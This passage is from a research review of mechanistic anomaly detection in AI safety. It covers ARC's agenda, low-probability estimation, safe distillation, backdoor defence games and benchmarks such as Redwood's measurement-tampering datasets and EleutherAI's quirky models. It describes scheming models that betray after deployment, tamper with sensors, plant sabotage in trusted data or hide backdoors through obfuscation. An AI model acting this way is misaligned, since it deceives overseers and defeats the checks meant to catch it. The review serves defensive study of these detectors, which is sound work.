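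The two-sensor rule is a partial answer, because a detector that follows it may drop only what isn't needed to explain the trusted set, and almost nothing in the trusted set would make sense without gravity. More practically, ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* points out that developers can supervise an AI's actions closely and look for signs that it is delegating the tampering to others.

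Finally, suppose the thief tries to doctor every camera, while the AI protects both the cameras and the diamond. If the detector deletes half of the AI's actions, half of the cameras show the thief's false picture and the rest don't, so the honest AI appears to have tampered with them. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution.

### A betrayal for the usual reason

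A definition could also miss a real betrayal. Matolcsi describes a scheming model that always does whatever will help it gain power in the long run. Its good behaviour and its eventual betrayal have the same reason, much as in Filan's example of an AI that is always waiting to take over. A broad definition of the usual reason may cover the betrayal, while a narrow one will cause many false alarms. Matolcsi never understood why ARC believed there had to be a workable definition in between.

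ARC replies by looking at what makes the model's outputs vary rather than at what the model ultimately wants. The 2022 post describes a hypothetical model that predicts videos and wants as many paperclips in the world as possible. In training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive. Its predictions vary between videos because its beliefs about them vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. After deployment, it gives deliberately false predictions to help a robot rebellion. It still wants paperclips and uses the same parts of the network, but its predictions now vary with its strategy. The decision to be honest never changed on the trusted set, so it explained none of the variation there, and a change in it is therefore a new mechanism.

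This seems a good answer to Matolcsi's schemer, and the same reasoning catches the model that waits for day 50. But a detector that reacts whenever something previously constant changes will also react to a new calendar year, so catching the schemer this way means more false alarms.

### A trusted set that isn't clean

ARC's reply also assumes that the model stayed honest throughout the trusted set. Matolcsi points out that a scheming model may already have carried out small, unnoticed acts of subversion in training. π would then include this variation in the model's strategy, so a later betrayal would have precedents in the trusted set. If such acts accounted for more than ε of the behaviour on the trusted set, the detector would treat further acts of the same kind as normal.

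A formal definition can't correct for sabotage in the trusted set, because it defines "normal" by reference to that set. The sabotage would count as normal, and a detector that let it pass would be applying the definition correctly. Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to assemble a set that is both diverse enough to be useful and free of misaligned behaviour. This makes false alarms harder to reduce, because the obvious remedy is to add more varied cases to the trusted set, and someone has to check each one.

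Xu tentatively suggested starting from a network with random weights. Such a network can't hack the sensors, so if the cameras show a diamond, the diamond is there. Developers could then ask whether the diamond appears for the same reasons when a more sophisticated version of the model is running. But a random network can't stop a thief either. Each time the model learned a new way to protect the diamond, the developers would face the problem of the clever defence again.

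### Different mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

Even with a clean trusted set and a sound definition, there may be no practical way to tell which of two mechanisms is at work. ARC's best example comes from testing whether a number n is prime. The Fermat test picks a random smaller number a and checks whether aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. Every prime passes, and nearly every other number fails. The exceptions, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor of 561.

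If an AI has learned only the Fermat test and has to find a large prime with some rare property, it may return a Carmichael number, and nothing in its calculation would distinguish that number from a prime. Similarly, a model might predict smiling faces on camera both when people are happy and when someone has tampered with the cameras, without containing anything that distinguishes the two cases.

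This isn't a true counterexample, since mathematicians have better tests that tell primes from Carmichael numbers, and ARC knew of no case where such a test was missing. But people had the Fermat test long before they found the better ones in the 1970s, and a model could get stuck in the same way. In the same post, Christiano guessed there was perhaps a 20 percent chance that some formal version of "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and sufficient to rule out tampering.

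This possibility would limit detectors more than labels. Someone who multiplies 3, 11 and 17 knows that the result isn't prime, even if it passes every available primality test. Similarly, a benchmark builder who plants an anomaly may know that a case is anomalous even when no practical detector could identify it.

### Closer oversight of unfamiliar cases

Many of the false alarms matter less if someone can check them. Xu described a simple procedure to Filan in which developers list every mechanism that is active on the trusted set, then flag and inspect everything else. If a flagged case is harmless, they add its mechanism to the list. He thought this could be enough in a world that doesn't change too fast, where the AI can do its job without novel actions that people don't understand and inspectors can take their time. He saw it as a more limited hope than a detector that handles new situations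 by itself. He guessed that ARC would most likely end up with neither, but that if it got one, it would probably get both.

Similarly, for the treacherous turn, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and oversee it more closely, according to the 2022 post. An AI with this restriction could still be very useful, and could even carry out plans that no person understands, as long as the diamond appears on camera by the usual mechanism. But for tampering, according to the post, a detector has to cope with unfamiliar situations.

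Oversight is a strong reply to false alarms for the treacherous turn, provided the alarm comes before the harm and there aren't too many alarms to inspect. If Matolcsi is right about the drills, there could be far too many. Oversight is a weaker reply for tampering, because the inspectors may have nothing to look at except camera footage that may be doctored.

### Labels for mechanism and labels for harm

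An inspector who clears a flagged case relies on a judgement that isn't part of the definition. Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center lists "something to align to" as a separate ingredient of the center's plan, meaning a mathematical function that scores model outputs or states of the world by how good they are. He considers this the most neglected part of the agenda. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* went further, arguing that nothing inside a model determines which differences in its computation matter to people.

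Replying to a different comment, Christiano explained how ARC's methods might still help detect harm. Someone could ask for the probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, and that probability should jump when a model starts an attempt to take over, although the methods would never report that the model is "trying" to do so. The person asking has to supply the idea of something horribly wrong. Christiano also acknowledged that this question would miss a takeover that no investigation could uncover.

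Benchmark builders face the same choice when they decide what to label as an anomaly. Suppose an untrusted set contains ten cases of tampering, ten clever defences and ten ordinary days, and a detector gives the tampering and the defences the same high score and the ordinary days a low one. If the label means "different mechanism", the detector is perfect, with an AUROC of 1. If it means "harmful", each tampering case scores higher than the ten ordinary days but ties with the ten defences, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. With 990 ordinary days instead of ten, it would be 0.995, and few people would notice that the detector can't distinguish tampering from defences.

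Benchmark builders could use a finished definition to label which cases involve a different mechanism. To label which cases are harmful, someone still has to decide that stopping a thief is fine and fooling the cameras is not. In cases this simple, benchmark builders can already decide that without a formal definition.

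## What has been defined so far

By late 2026, mechanistic anomaly detection still had no well-defined conjecture behind it. Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote around mid-2026 that he couldn't "even begin to articulate" how it would work, and he doubted that any of his colleagues could. Four things come before it in his list of what ARC's plan needs: methods for estimating a model's behaviour from its weights, tools for recording structure as training adds it to the model, a way to handle real-world data, and a standard of good behaviour. Benchmark builders who wait for the definition will probably have to wait for at least the first two, and then for someone to resume work on the definition.

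ARC has made most of its recent progress on the first ingredient. That work has produced a measurable target, but not a definition of an anomaly. ARC and others have also defined several narrower problems precisely enough for a benchmark to have exact answers.

### The matching sampling principle

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a post from 2025, starts from a simple scheme for training catastrophes out of a model M. Developers build a detector C that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. They search for inputs that make a catastrophe likely, then train M to make catastrophes less likely. To do this they need E[C(M(x))], the rate of catastrophes over some distribution of inputs, but they can't estimate it by random sampling if catastrophes are very rare.

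Knowing something about the structure of a model and its inputs can greatly reduce the sampling needed to estimate how often catastrophes occur. Suppose C returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, and the structure shows that they are independent. If each holds in one case in a million, the rate of catastrophes is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling alone would take about 10¹⁸ inputs to find a single catastrophe. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each rate separately and multiply, using about a million inputs for each, or three million in all. That is a bare minimum, since a million inputs have more than a one-in-three chance of including no case where the condition holds. But even a hundred million inputs per condition, enough to estimate each rate to within about 10 percent, would be far fewer than 10¹⁸.

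This shortcut is reliable only if the three conditions are independent. If the model had some strategy that made all three hold together, the true rate would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. So the explanation has to account for whatever links the conditions.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that estimates based on structure can always do at least as well as sampling. For every network architecture, there should be an estimator that takes a network's weights θ, a tolerance ε, and an explanation π of roughly the same length as θ. It should run in about the time it takes to run the network on 1/ε² random inputs, and its error should satisfy

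(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the network's output)

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. For example, if ε = 0.01 and the variance is 1, the estimator can use as much compute as 10,000 runs of the network and may be off by about 0.01.

As stated, the conjecture has a loophole, because π could contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The estimator must give the average over x for a context chosen at random, and its error only has to match sampling on average over contexts. There are far too many contexts for π to list all the answers. ARC also has a version in which a second algorithm must find π by observing training, in about the time training takes. This roughly doubles the computation needed to produce a model, an increase ARC considers small relative to the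 benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

The last requirement is that the estimate be mechanistic, or deductive. ARC still can't define this formally and gives an example instead. Suppose a rough argument gives an estimate of 0 for the average of a function of n yes-or-no inputs, but the function then outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs tried. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, which counts the hundred known cases and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest, unless π contains a reason why the rest should be similar. Winer's working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. An estimator can still pick cases to examine at random, as long as it doesn't generalise from them.

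Another example shows why ARC thinks such a cautious estimator could do as well as sampling. A circuit with 100 input bits might seem as if it should output 1 half the time but actually do so 49 percent of the time. Noticing the discrepancy takes about 10,000 samples. Perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. Nothing explains the 49 percent, which is well within the range of chance. But once π includes the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer.

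Before the principle, ARC had no particular standard for deciding whether an estimation method was good enough. Now anyone can give a proposed method and a sampler the same amount of compute and compare their errors, without first agreeing on what an explanation is.

### Random networks

The clearest success so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and applies a fixed function to every result. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights over random inputs, without running the network on any input. They started from the known distribution of the inputs and applied a form of cumulant propagation layer by layer.

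In a wide network, the covariance between two different units is usually small, shrinking like 1/√n as the width n grows, so the method can ignore its higher powers. Because a unit's own variance doesn't shrink, Wu and colleagues use a separate, more precise treatment for terms in which a unit appears more than once. A version that treated both in the same way had errors too large to compete with sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that researchers at the Alignment Research Center found such details only because their goal was to beat sampling, although the general method had existed since 2022.

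Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with a fixed number of layers whose fixed function is a polynomial, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best new algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², provided ε² is at most on the order of 1/n². Their experiments used a more common function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. With four hidden layers of 256 units each, their best algorithms were more accurate than sampling for amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They often took longer to run, because nobody had seriously optimised them for the hardware.

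The advantage was larger for rare events. Sampling N inputs gives almost no information about an event much rarer than one in N. With about the same amount of arithmetic, the new algorithm sometimes came within 30 percent of the true probability for events a hundred times rarer than one in N.

All of this is for untrained networks, and the methods get worse as networks get deeper. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is now inviting outsiders to improve them. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, which appeared by May 2026, asks contestants to estimate the average output of random networks with eight hidden layers of 256 units, and offers at least $100,000 in prizes in the later rounds. Entries are scored by mean squared error under a compute limit. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expects the best methods to avoid it. The contest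 therefore doesn't need a definition of "mechanistic". It also has no anomaly labels, and the organisers can get the right answers by running each network on enough inputs.

### From random to trained networks

Trained networks are much harder. In a random network, the largest departures from a bell curve are in the low-order cumulants that the algorithm tracks. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and π would have to include information about which ones.

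*AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, shows how hard this is even for tiny networks. It is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has focused on the models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. An explanation of a model has to yield an estimate of its accuracy, which should be at least as good as an estimate from sampling with the same amount of computing.

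| Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | wrong about once in 13,000 cases | yes |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | no |

In a list of two, the second-largest number is the smaller one. The 10-parameter model's preference for one position over the other is a weighted difference of the two numbers, with weights that depend on which of six regions the pair falls in. In four regions, the right weight only needs to be larger. In the other two, the weights have to be almost equal, and they match to about one part in 2,048. The mismatch makes the model wrong in a thin wedge of cases, about one in 13,000, which is very close to its measured error rate. Getting this precision by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

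ARC also scores this explanation using a method it calls surprise accounting, which developed from the rough 2022 formula for an explanation's quality. The method counts, in bits, what the explanation needed to check and find true, then adds any surprise that remains in the result. The researchers checked 14 yes-or-no facts about the weights (14 bits), which weight was larger in four regions (4 bits), and the near-equality in two regions (22 bits). Almost no surprise remained, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC considers a model fully understood if the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. This model plausibly meets that standard, because training probably had to tune the nearly equal weights. The same region-by-region checking would fail this test on a much deeper network, since the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

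For the 432-parameter model, the researchers worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden units do. Some of these units track the largest number seen so far, leaving out one recent entry. The researchers used this idea to build a larger model by hand that is 99 percent accurate. Most of the other units in the trained model have dense connections that are harder to interpret. The researchers couldn't turn their partial understanding into a competitive estimate and challenged others to do so. Because a single estimate might be right by luck, a method has to do well on average over many copies of the model with noise added to the weights.

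In a comment posted by June 2026, Jacob Hilton of ARC later described others' progress on this challenge as "fairly marginal". A commenter under *Returning to ARC* has since claimed to have derived the model's accuracy from its weights, matching the sampled figure to six decimal places. The code is private, and the match may well mean that both figures come from the same inputs, because an independent sample would need tens of billions of inputs to be that accurate.

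Christiano described ARC's current plan for trained networks in a 2026 comment under Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). ARC used to imagine a single estimator G(X | π) for a quantity X, but now imagines a family of estimators G_m(X | π), where m is the amount of computing available. If X comes from a random network, π can be empty. If X comes from a trained network, π describes the structure from training, and the estimator uses its computing budget m to handle unstructured details. ARC hopes that a network with a trillion parameters would have a single explanation of about the same size that helps answer typical questions about it. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need another n bits of advice.

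This plan responds to the problem Matolcsi considered most likely to cause failure. A language model given "Barack" will predict "Obama", but nothing inside the model can explain why a man of that name became famous, so some facts have to go unexplained. If "Obama follows Barack" can be accepted as a brute fact about the data, however, it is unclear why "the model behaves nicely when asked" can't be accepted too. In 2025, ARC was even willing to treat the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact.

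Christiano says that ARC now wants to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation, taking only facts about the data as given. For example, it should be possible to derive how much less often a chess model wins after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing out games. ARC would prefer the facts about the data to be simple. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's parameters, whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. Winer argues for trusting samples of data but not samples of a model's behaviour, because gradient descent has heavily optimised the model, but not the data, to look good to people.

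Christiano calls these answers less ambiguous and more falsifiable than the old ones, which seems fair. He acknowledges that they also make the plan more ambitious. For anomaly detection, they clarify what π has to contain, but not how to work out which part of π accounts for the output on a particular input.

In *Returning to ARC* (summer 2026), Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. The goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do the same for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to make estimates that sampling can't provide. They don't include defining a normal mechanism. If ARC is going to fail, Christiano sees a significant probability that it will know within 6 to 12 months. Matolcsi reported in 2025 that people at ARC usually gave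 its ambitious plans a 10 to 20 percent chance, and that his own estimate would be much lower.

### Low-probability estimation

Estimating an average is a safety test when the average is the rate of a catastrophe, and this task is called low-probability estimation. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes the problem as follows. Given a distribution of inputs, a model, and a formal specification of a catastrophe, one must estimate the probability of the catastrophe when it is too rare to find by random sampling. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure may be extremely rare on today's inputs and common later.

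Hilton's team tried several methods of estimating the probability of a rare output, a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, in trained language models with one to four layers. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects the estimate for having searched, did best. Methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations, which are the closest to ARC's theory, came second, and ordinary sampling came last. Hilton still argued that examining a model's internals is more promising than treating it as a black box.

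Estimating the probability of a rare event, such as a catastrophe, avoids some of the trouble with defining anomalies. If an AI stops a thief with a clever new defence, that doesn't count towards the probability of a catastrophe, however unusual the mechanism. A benchmark for this task needs no anomaly labels, and its builders can check the estimates by brute force if they choose events that are rare but not too rare.

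But they need a formal specification of the catastrophe. For the vault, a specification based on camera footage would miss any tampering that the footage doesn't reveal. They also need a formal distribution of inputs. A generative network could produce realistic inputs, but it would be trained on real data, so the unexplained facts about the world would reappear inside it. In the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Hilton came to agree with Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment can avoid the question of such facts. The only exception he and his colleagues could think of was low-probability estimation with both the inputs and the catastrophe formally specified, and they didn't find it especially compelling.

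### Safe distillation

Safe distillation is a special case of anomaly detection that ARC often uses because it has a clear definition. Suppose developers have a trusted model T that gives good answers but takes a very long time to run. They train a faster model U to give the same answers. U may be a schemer that imitates T in training and betrays its developers once they deploy it. An anomaly is any case where U's answer differs from the one T would have given. The detector has to find these cases in about the time U takes to run, so it can't run T.

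A benchmark builder could use this definition now by running T in advance on every untrusted input to get the labels. Matolcsi says ARC thinks it will definitely need to solve safe distillation on the way to solving anomaly detection in general.

A fast detector may be possible. If U can usually predict T's answer, the information to do so must be somewhere in U, and a detector might be able to read it even when U gives a different answer. But nobody knows how to use T to find that information. ARC's vague idea was to look for parts of U that play the same role as parts of T.

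Matolcsi objects that there may be no such parts. In his example, U is a strong chess-playing network and T is minimax, which works through every possible continuation to the end of the game. The two often choose the same move, but sometimes U deliberately plays a bad one, and the detector has to catch this. Minimax takes exponential time to search an enormous tree of positions, and Matolcsi can't imagine matching pieces of that tree to activations in U. He is almost as pessimistic about more realistic cases, such as a U that answers in a single pass through the network and a T that reasons at length in words. If the models can also search the web or consult people, an explanation of why they agree has to include facts about the web and people.

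The chess case is also hard to use in a benchmark, because nobody can run full minimax from the opening position to produce the labels. A builder could instead use endgames with only a few pieces, for which computers have already worked out perfect play. This would test whether a detector can recognise deliberate bad moves when U and T do not resemble each other.

The definition is exact because it refers only to answers, not mechanisms. It therefore counts an honest mistake by U as an anomaly, but not a case where U gives the same answer as T for a new and malicious reason. This is acceptable where T's answers are reliable, but the definition doesn't help with measurement tampering that T would also fail to notice.

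### The backdoor game

The Alignment Research Center has also studied a formal definition of backdoors. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu describe a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker modifies a function from a given class so that it gives a different output on one input, the trigger, but behaves as before almost everywhere else. The defender then tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input. If the defender can do this with high enough probability, the class is "defendable".

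Under the rules, the trigger is random, and the attacker's strategy has to work for whichever trigger comes up. This restriction makes defence possible, because an attacker who could choose the trigger freely could pick an input about which the defender could learn nothing from the rest of the function's behaviour.

If the trigger is random, a defender who can learn functions of the relevant kind from examples can run the suspect function on many random inputs, learn a copy of it from the results, and compare the two on each new input. The examples almost never include the trigger, so the copy will probably lack the backdoor and disagree with the suspect function on the trigger. The paper proves that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. The converse is false, and small decision trees, for example, are easier to defend than to learn. With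 unlimited computing power, whether a class can be defended depends essentially on its VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is, which also determines whether the class can be learned.

For programs in general, the result is negative if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, as most cryptographers believe. This technique scrambles a program so that no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent programs the scrambled version came from. An attacker could use it to hide a backdoor in an ordinary circuit of moderate size so well that no efficient defender could find the trigger.

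Winer writes that if someone could scramble a network's weights in this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore plans to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it appears. In the usual form of the task, the detector gets only the finished model and some inputs. A benchmark that also supplied checkpoints from training would test something closer to ARC's plan, and it could include anomalies that might be impossible to find without them.

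The game makes the label exact because the trigger is the input on which the attacker changed the output. Like safe distillation, it does not refer to mechanisms. It also assumes that a clean function existed before the attack. A model that learned during training to act differently when its input signals an opportunity, such as evidence that nobody is overseeing it, has no clean original, and that signal is not random.

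### Anomalies in a causal graph

Research on faults in real-world data does offer a definition that refers to mechanisms. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) distinguishes an error in recording a value from a change in the process that produced it. For example, an odd pressure reading in a factory may mean that the sensor is broken or that something in the factory has changed. In this paper, a "mechanistic anomaly" is a change in the factory, not in the internal workings of an AI model.

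They start with a causal graph, which shows which variables directly affect which others. Each variable has a true value X* and a measured value X, which are normally equal. Their definitions are

X* = (1 − Z) × f(causes, noise) + Z × O

X = (1 − W) × X* + W × O′

where O and O′ are arbitrary replacement values and the switches Z and W are normally 0. If Z is 1, there is a mechanistic anomaly: the true value no longer depends on its usual causes, and anything further down the graph is affected too. If W is 1, there is a measurement anomaly: only the recorded value is wrong, and everything further down still depends on the true one.

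Suppose a heater warms a tank and the tank's temperature determines its pressure. One day the thermometer reads too low for the heater's setting. If the pressure is normal for that setting, the thermometer is probably broken, because that one fault explains both readings. If the pressure is as low as the thermometer reading implies, the tank is cooler than it should be, and the link between heater and temperature has changed. Suhr and colleagues likewise prefer explanations with fewer separate faults. They prove that for a broad class of graphs, the data generally determine how often each type of fault occurs at each variable.

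The exception is a variable that doesn't affect any other variable in the graph. If nobody measured the pressure, a broken thermometer and a cool tank would look the same. Similarly, a camera alone can't show whether the diamond in the vault has disappeared or the camera has failed. A second measurement that depends on the diamond can help, as it does in ARC's two-sensor rule.

But this approach has trouble with deliberate tampering. It assumes that the graph has no hidden common causes, and a thief who doctors both the camera and the pressure plate is a hidden common cause. It also treats faults as independent, which makes a coordinated attack look less likely than it is. If the thief doctors both sensors perfectly, every reading is normal and consistent with the others, so the data contain nothing to flag.

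If the definition is applied to the individual units of a neural network, Z is always 0. The graph is known exactly, because it is the network's wiring, but each unit computes the same function of its inputs even when the network's input contains a trigger, so no mechanism in the sense of Suhr and colleagues ever breaks. A useful definition of a mechanistic anomaly in a network would first require grouping the units into larger variables whose usual relationships can fail, and the result would depend on the grouping.

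## Benchmarks with planted anomalies

Without a formal definition of a normal mechanism, benchmark builders have labelled things they can check directly, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault, which name appears in a prompt, or whether a picture contains a trigger. These labels are mostly reliable, but it is harder to tell whether a detector that agrees with them has detected a change of mechanism or some other difference between the normal and anomalous examples.

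### Measurement tampering

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research turned the vault story into four datasets. Each example pairs a text with several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the detector never receives. On the trusted set, every measurement matches the truth. On the untrusted set, the measurements are sometimes all positive when the true answer is negative. Roger and colleagues call these cases "fake positives" and those where the positive measurements are correct "real positives".

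A detector starts from a language model trained to predict the measurements. The detector's AUROC measures only how well it ranks real positives above fake ones, so the easy cases, in which a measurement already shows a problem, don't affect the score.

The inputs in the diamond dataset are short Python programs. The vault is a list that contains a Diamond object, and a "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code that may change it. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In one fake positive, the protector rewrites the functions that report the shine and the description, and adds a rock as hard as a diamond. The robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements still look right. The true answer is whether the list still contains a Diamond object after the code runs.

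Roger and colleagues decided what counts as normal by writing the possible actions themselves. They wrote 29 easy templates, which never make all the measurements positive when the diamond is gone, and 76 hard ones, which can. Trusted programs use only the easy templates. The label depends on whether the diamond survives, so a case where a strange new defence saves it is still a real positive, and the benchmark doesn't penalise a detector for accepting it.

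Programs were still ambiguous if the diamond was in the vault but someone had also rigged the hardness measurement to be positive even without it. The outcome in these cases is fine, but the measurement no longer depends on the diamond in the usual way. Roger and colleagues left these programs, which were half of the data they generated, out of the test data, reasoning that a detector of diamonds and a detector of tampering would both be useful. The remaining labels are clear partly because the researchers removed the cases that a definition of a normal mechanism would have had to settle.

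The other datasets use different sources of truth:

| Dataset | What the label records | Source of the label | Trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still there | Running the code | Programs with easy actions only |
| Generated stories | An AI really reached its profit target | GPT-4's answer | Simply written stories from a narrower set of prompts |
| Text properties | A text meets the last condition on a list | GPT-4's answer | A separate set of conditions, without tampering |
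| Function correctness | A program is correct | Reference solutions, mostly by GPT-4 | Functions of four lines or fewer |

In the generated stories, an AI describes how it plans to make a certain amount of money. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, phoning the bank and analysing the transactions. Roger and colleagues included stories in which the AI would make real money by hacking or forgery, so a detector can't succeed just by flagging sinister plans. But the label's accuracy depends on GPT-4's judgement of what would happen next, because each story stops before anyone carries out the plan.

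The most successful detector overall was trained using examples of failed tampering. If someone rigs only two of three measurements, the measurements disagree, much like the cameras in ARC's proposal about half-finished tampering. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish inputs with disagreeing measurements from trusted ones. They then applied it to inputs on which all the measurements were positive, hoping that successful tampering would produce activations similar to those from failed tampering.

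Each detector was compared with simple baselines and with a probe trained on the true labels. The probe's score is only a rough ceiling, because a simple probe can miss information that the model represents in a more complicated way. Still, if the probe can't separate the real positives from the fake ones, a detector's low score is weak evidence about its quality.

On the diamond dataset, four techniques beat the baselines. Roger and colleagues describe these techniques' scores as close to the ceiling in one place and not close in another. On the stories, the probe for failed tampering did best but was far from perfect, and some baselines scored below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake positives above real ones. The same probe beat the baselines on text properties, again without getting near the ceiling. On function correctness, no technique did significantly better than the simplest baselines.

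Roger and colleagues couldn't tell whether the weaker results came from their techniques or from unrealistic data. In the text and function datasets, failed tampering doesn't leave strong evidence, so their best idea had less evidence to draw on. The models also predicted individual test results in the function dataset poorly, with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the measurements in the diamond dataset. The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, and newer ones would probably predict the tests better.

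Later in 2023, the team's *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* connected the task to the problem of training a strong model on labels from weaker ones. By 2024, Redwood had no concrete plans for follow-up work on the benchmark, according to Jenner and colleagues. They wanted more tasks as hard as function correctness, but with strong reasons to think a solution exists.

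### Quirky language models

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, published its first "quirky" models in December 2023. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and follows a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, as Keenan and colleagues describe it, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he believes that 12 + 14 is 36. The model has to label a given equation true or false as the character would. Sometimes the characters agree, since both would reject 12 + 14 = 50.

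The builders chose Alice's rule as the normal mechanism and labelled each example by the character in the prompt. The trusted set contained easy questions with Alice's name, and the detector had to recognise Bob's cases among hard questions. EleutherAI's first detector had an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 on the datasets where the model had learned a strong quirk.

A detector could also get a perfect score by checking each prompt for the name "Alice". Every trusted prompt contained it, so a prompt without it was unusual whatever rule the model followed. None of the detectors searched the text for names, but Johnston and colleagues noted that probes on the activations could pick up the same signal.

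They therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names, and separated the trusted and test sets more carefully:

| | Trusted set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Alice-like only | Alice-like and Bob-like |
| Names | Four Alice-like names | Twelve other names of each kind |
| Difficulty | Easiest quarter of the questions | Hardest quarter |
| Questions | From the training data | From the evaluation data |

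Now a normal test case also has an unfamiliar name and an unusually hard question, so a detector that flags anything unfamiliar will flag normal and anomalous cases alike.

With one standard detector on Mistral 7B, the change lowered the scores, often by a lot, or left them about the same on every dataset except modular addition. EleutherAI's original detector also did significantly worse. That was a little surprising, because the detector used probes trained to predict the model's answer, and a good probe of that kind ought to ignore the character's name. The drop suggests that the name had contributed to the earlier scores.

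#### Scores by model and dataset

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B, and tried many detectors on each. The best offline detector rescales the activations so that the trusted cases vary equally in every direction, then finds directions in which the untrusted cases vary more than the trusted ones. It gives high scores to cases that lie far out in those directions. Its mean AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The best online detectors reached 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama.

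These averages hide large differences between datasets. The table gives the average over the detectors and the score of the best one for some of the tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
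| Inference between sentences | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

Detection was easy on arithmetic but inconsistent elsewhere, and no detector did well on every model and task. The columns for the best detector overstate the performance to expect in practice, because picking that detector requires the labels. A developer who didn't know which cases were anomalous would have to choose a detector in advance.

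Trying more activation-based detectors would probably not help much. Across datasets and layers, the scores of two quite different ones had a correlation of 0.97, and another pair reached 0.99. These detectors seem to draw the same distinctions, and they do well where a straight boundary can separate Alice's cases from Bob's. Detectors based on attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network affects the answer, were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. They were worse overall but sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activations gave no signal. Simply combining activations and attributions did not improve the scores.

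Some of the low scores probably reflect problems in the data. On the science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99 percent of the easy examples and "false" for over 99 percent of the hard ones. Among Alice's city population questions, the share whose correct answer was "true" fell from 100 percent of the easy examples to 0 percent of the hard ones. These reversals were an unintended result of splitting the data by difficulty, since questions involving larger populations counted as easier. Johnston and colleagues kept both datasets to see how the shift would affect detectors. Mistral's detectors performed well on populations and badly on science, so the reversal alone doesn't explain the low scores.

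In other cases there was hardly any anomaly to find. The models often learned to answer correctly before they learned to imitate Bob, and sometimes they began to overfit before they had learned the difference. Johnston and colleagues report this for Mistral on modular addition and authors, and for Llama on science, hemispheres and authors. They say they excluded such combinations, but their breakdown by dataset still gives scores for several of them. It isn't clear whether Llama's average of 0.791 includes tasks on which the model never learned the quirk. If it does, the average understates how well the detectors work when there is an anomaly to detect.

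#### Bob's name or Bob's rule

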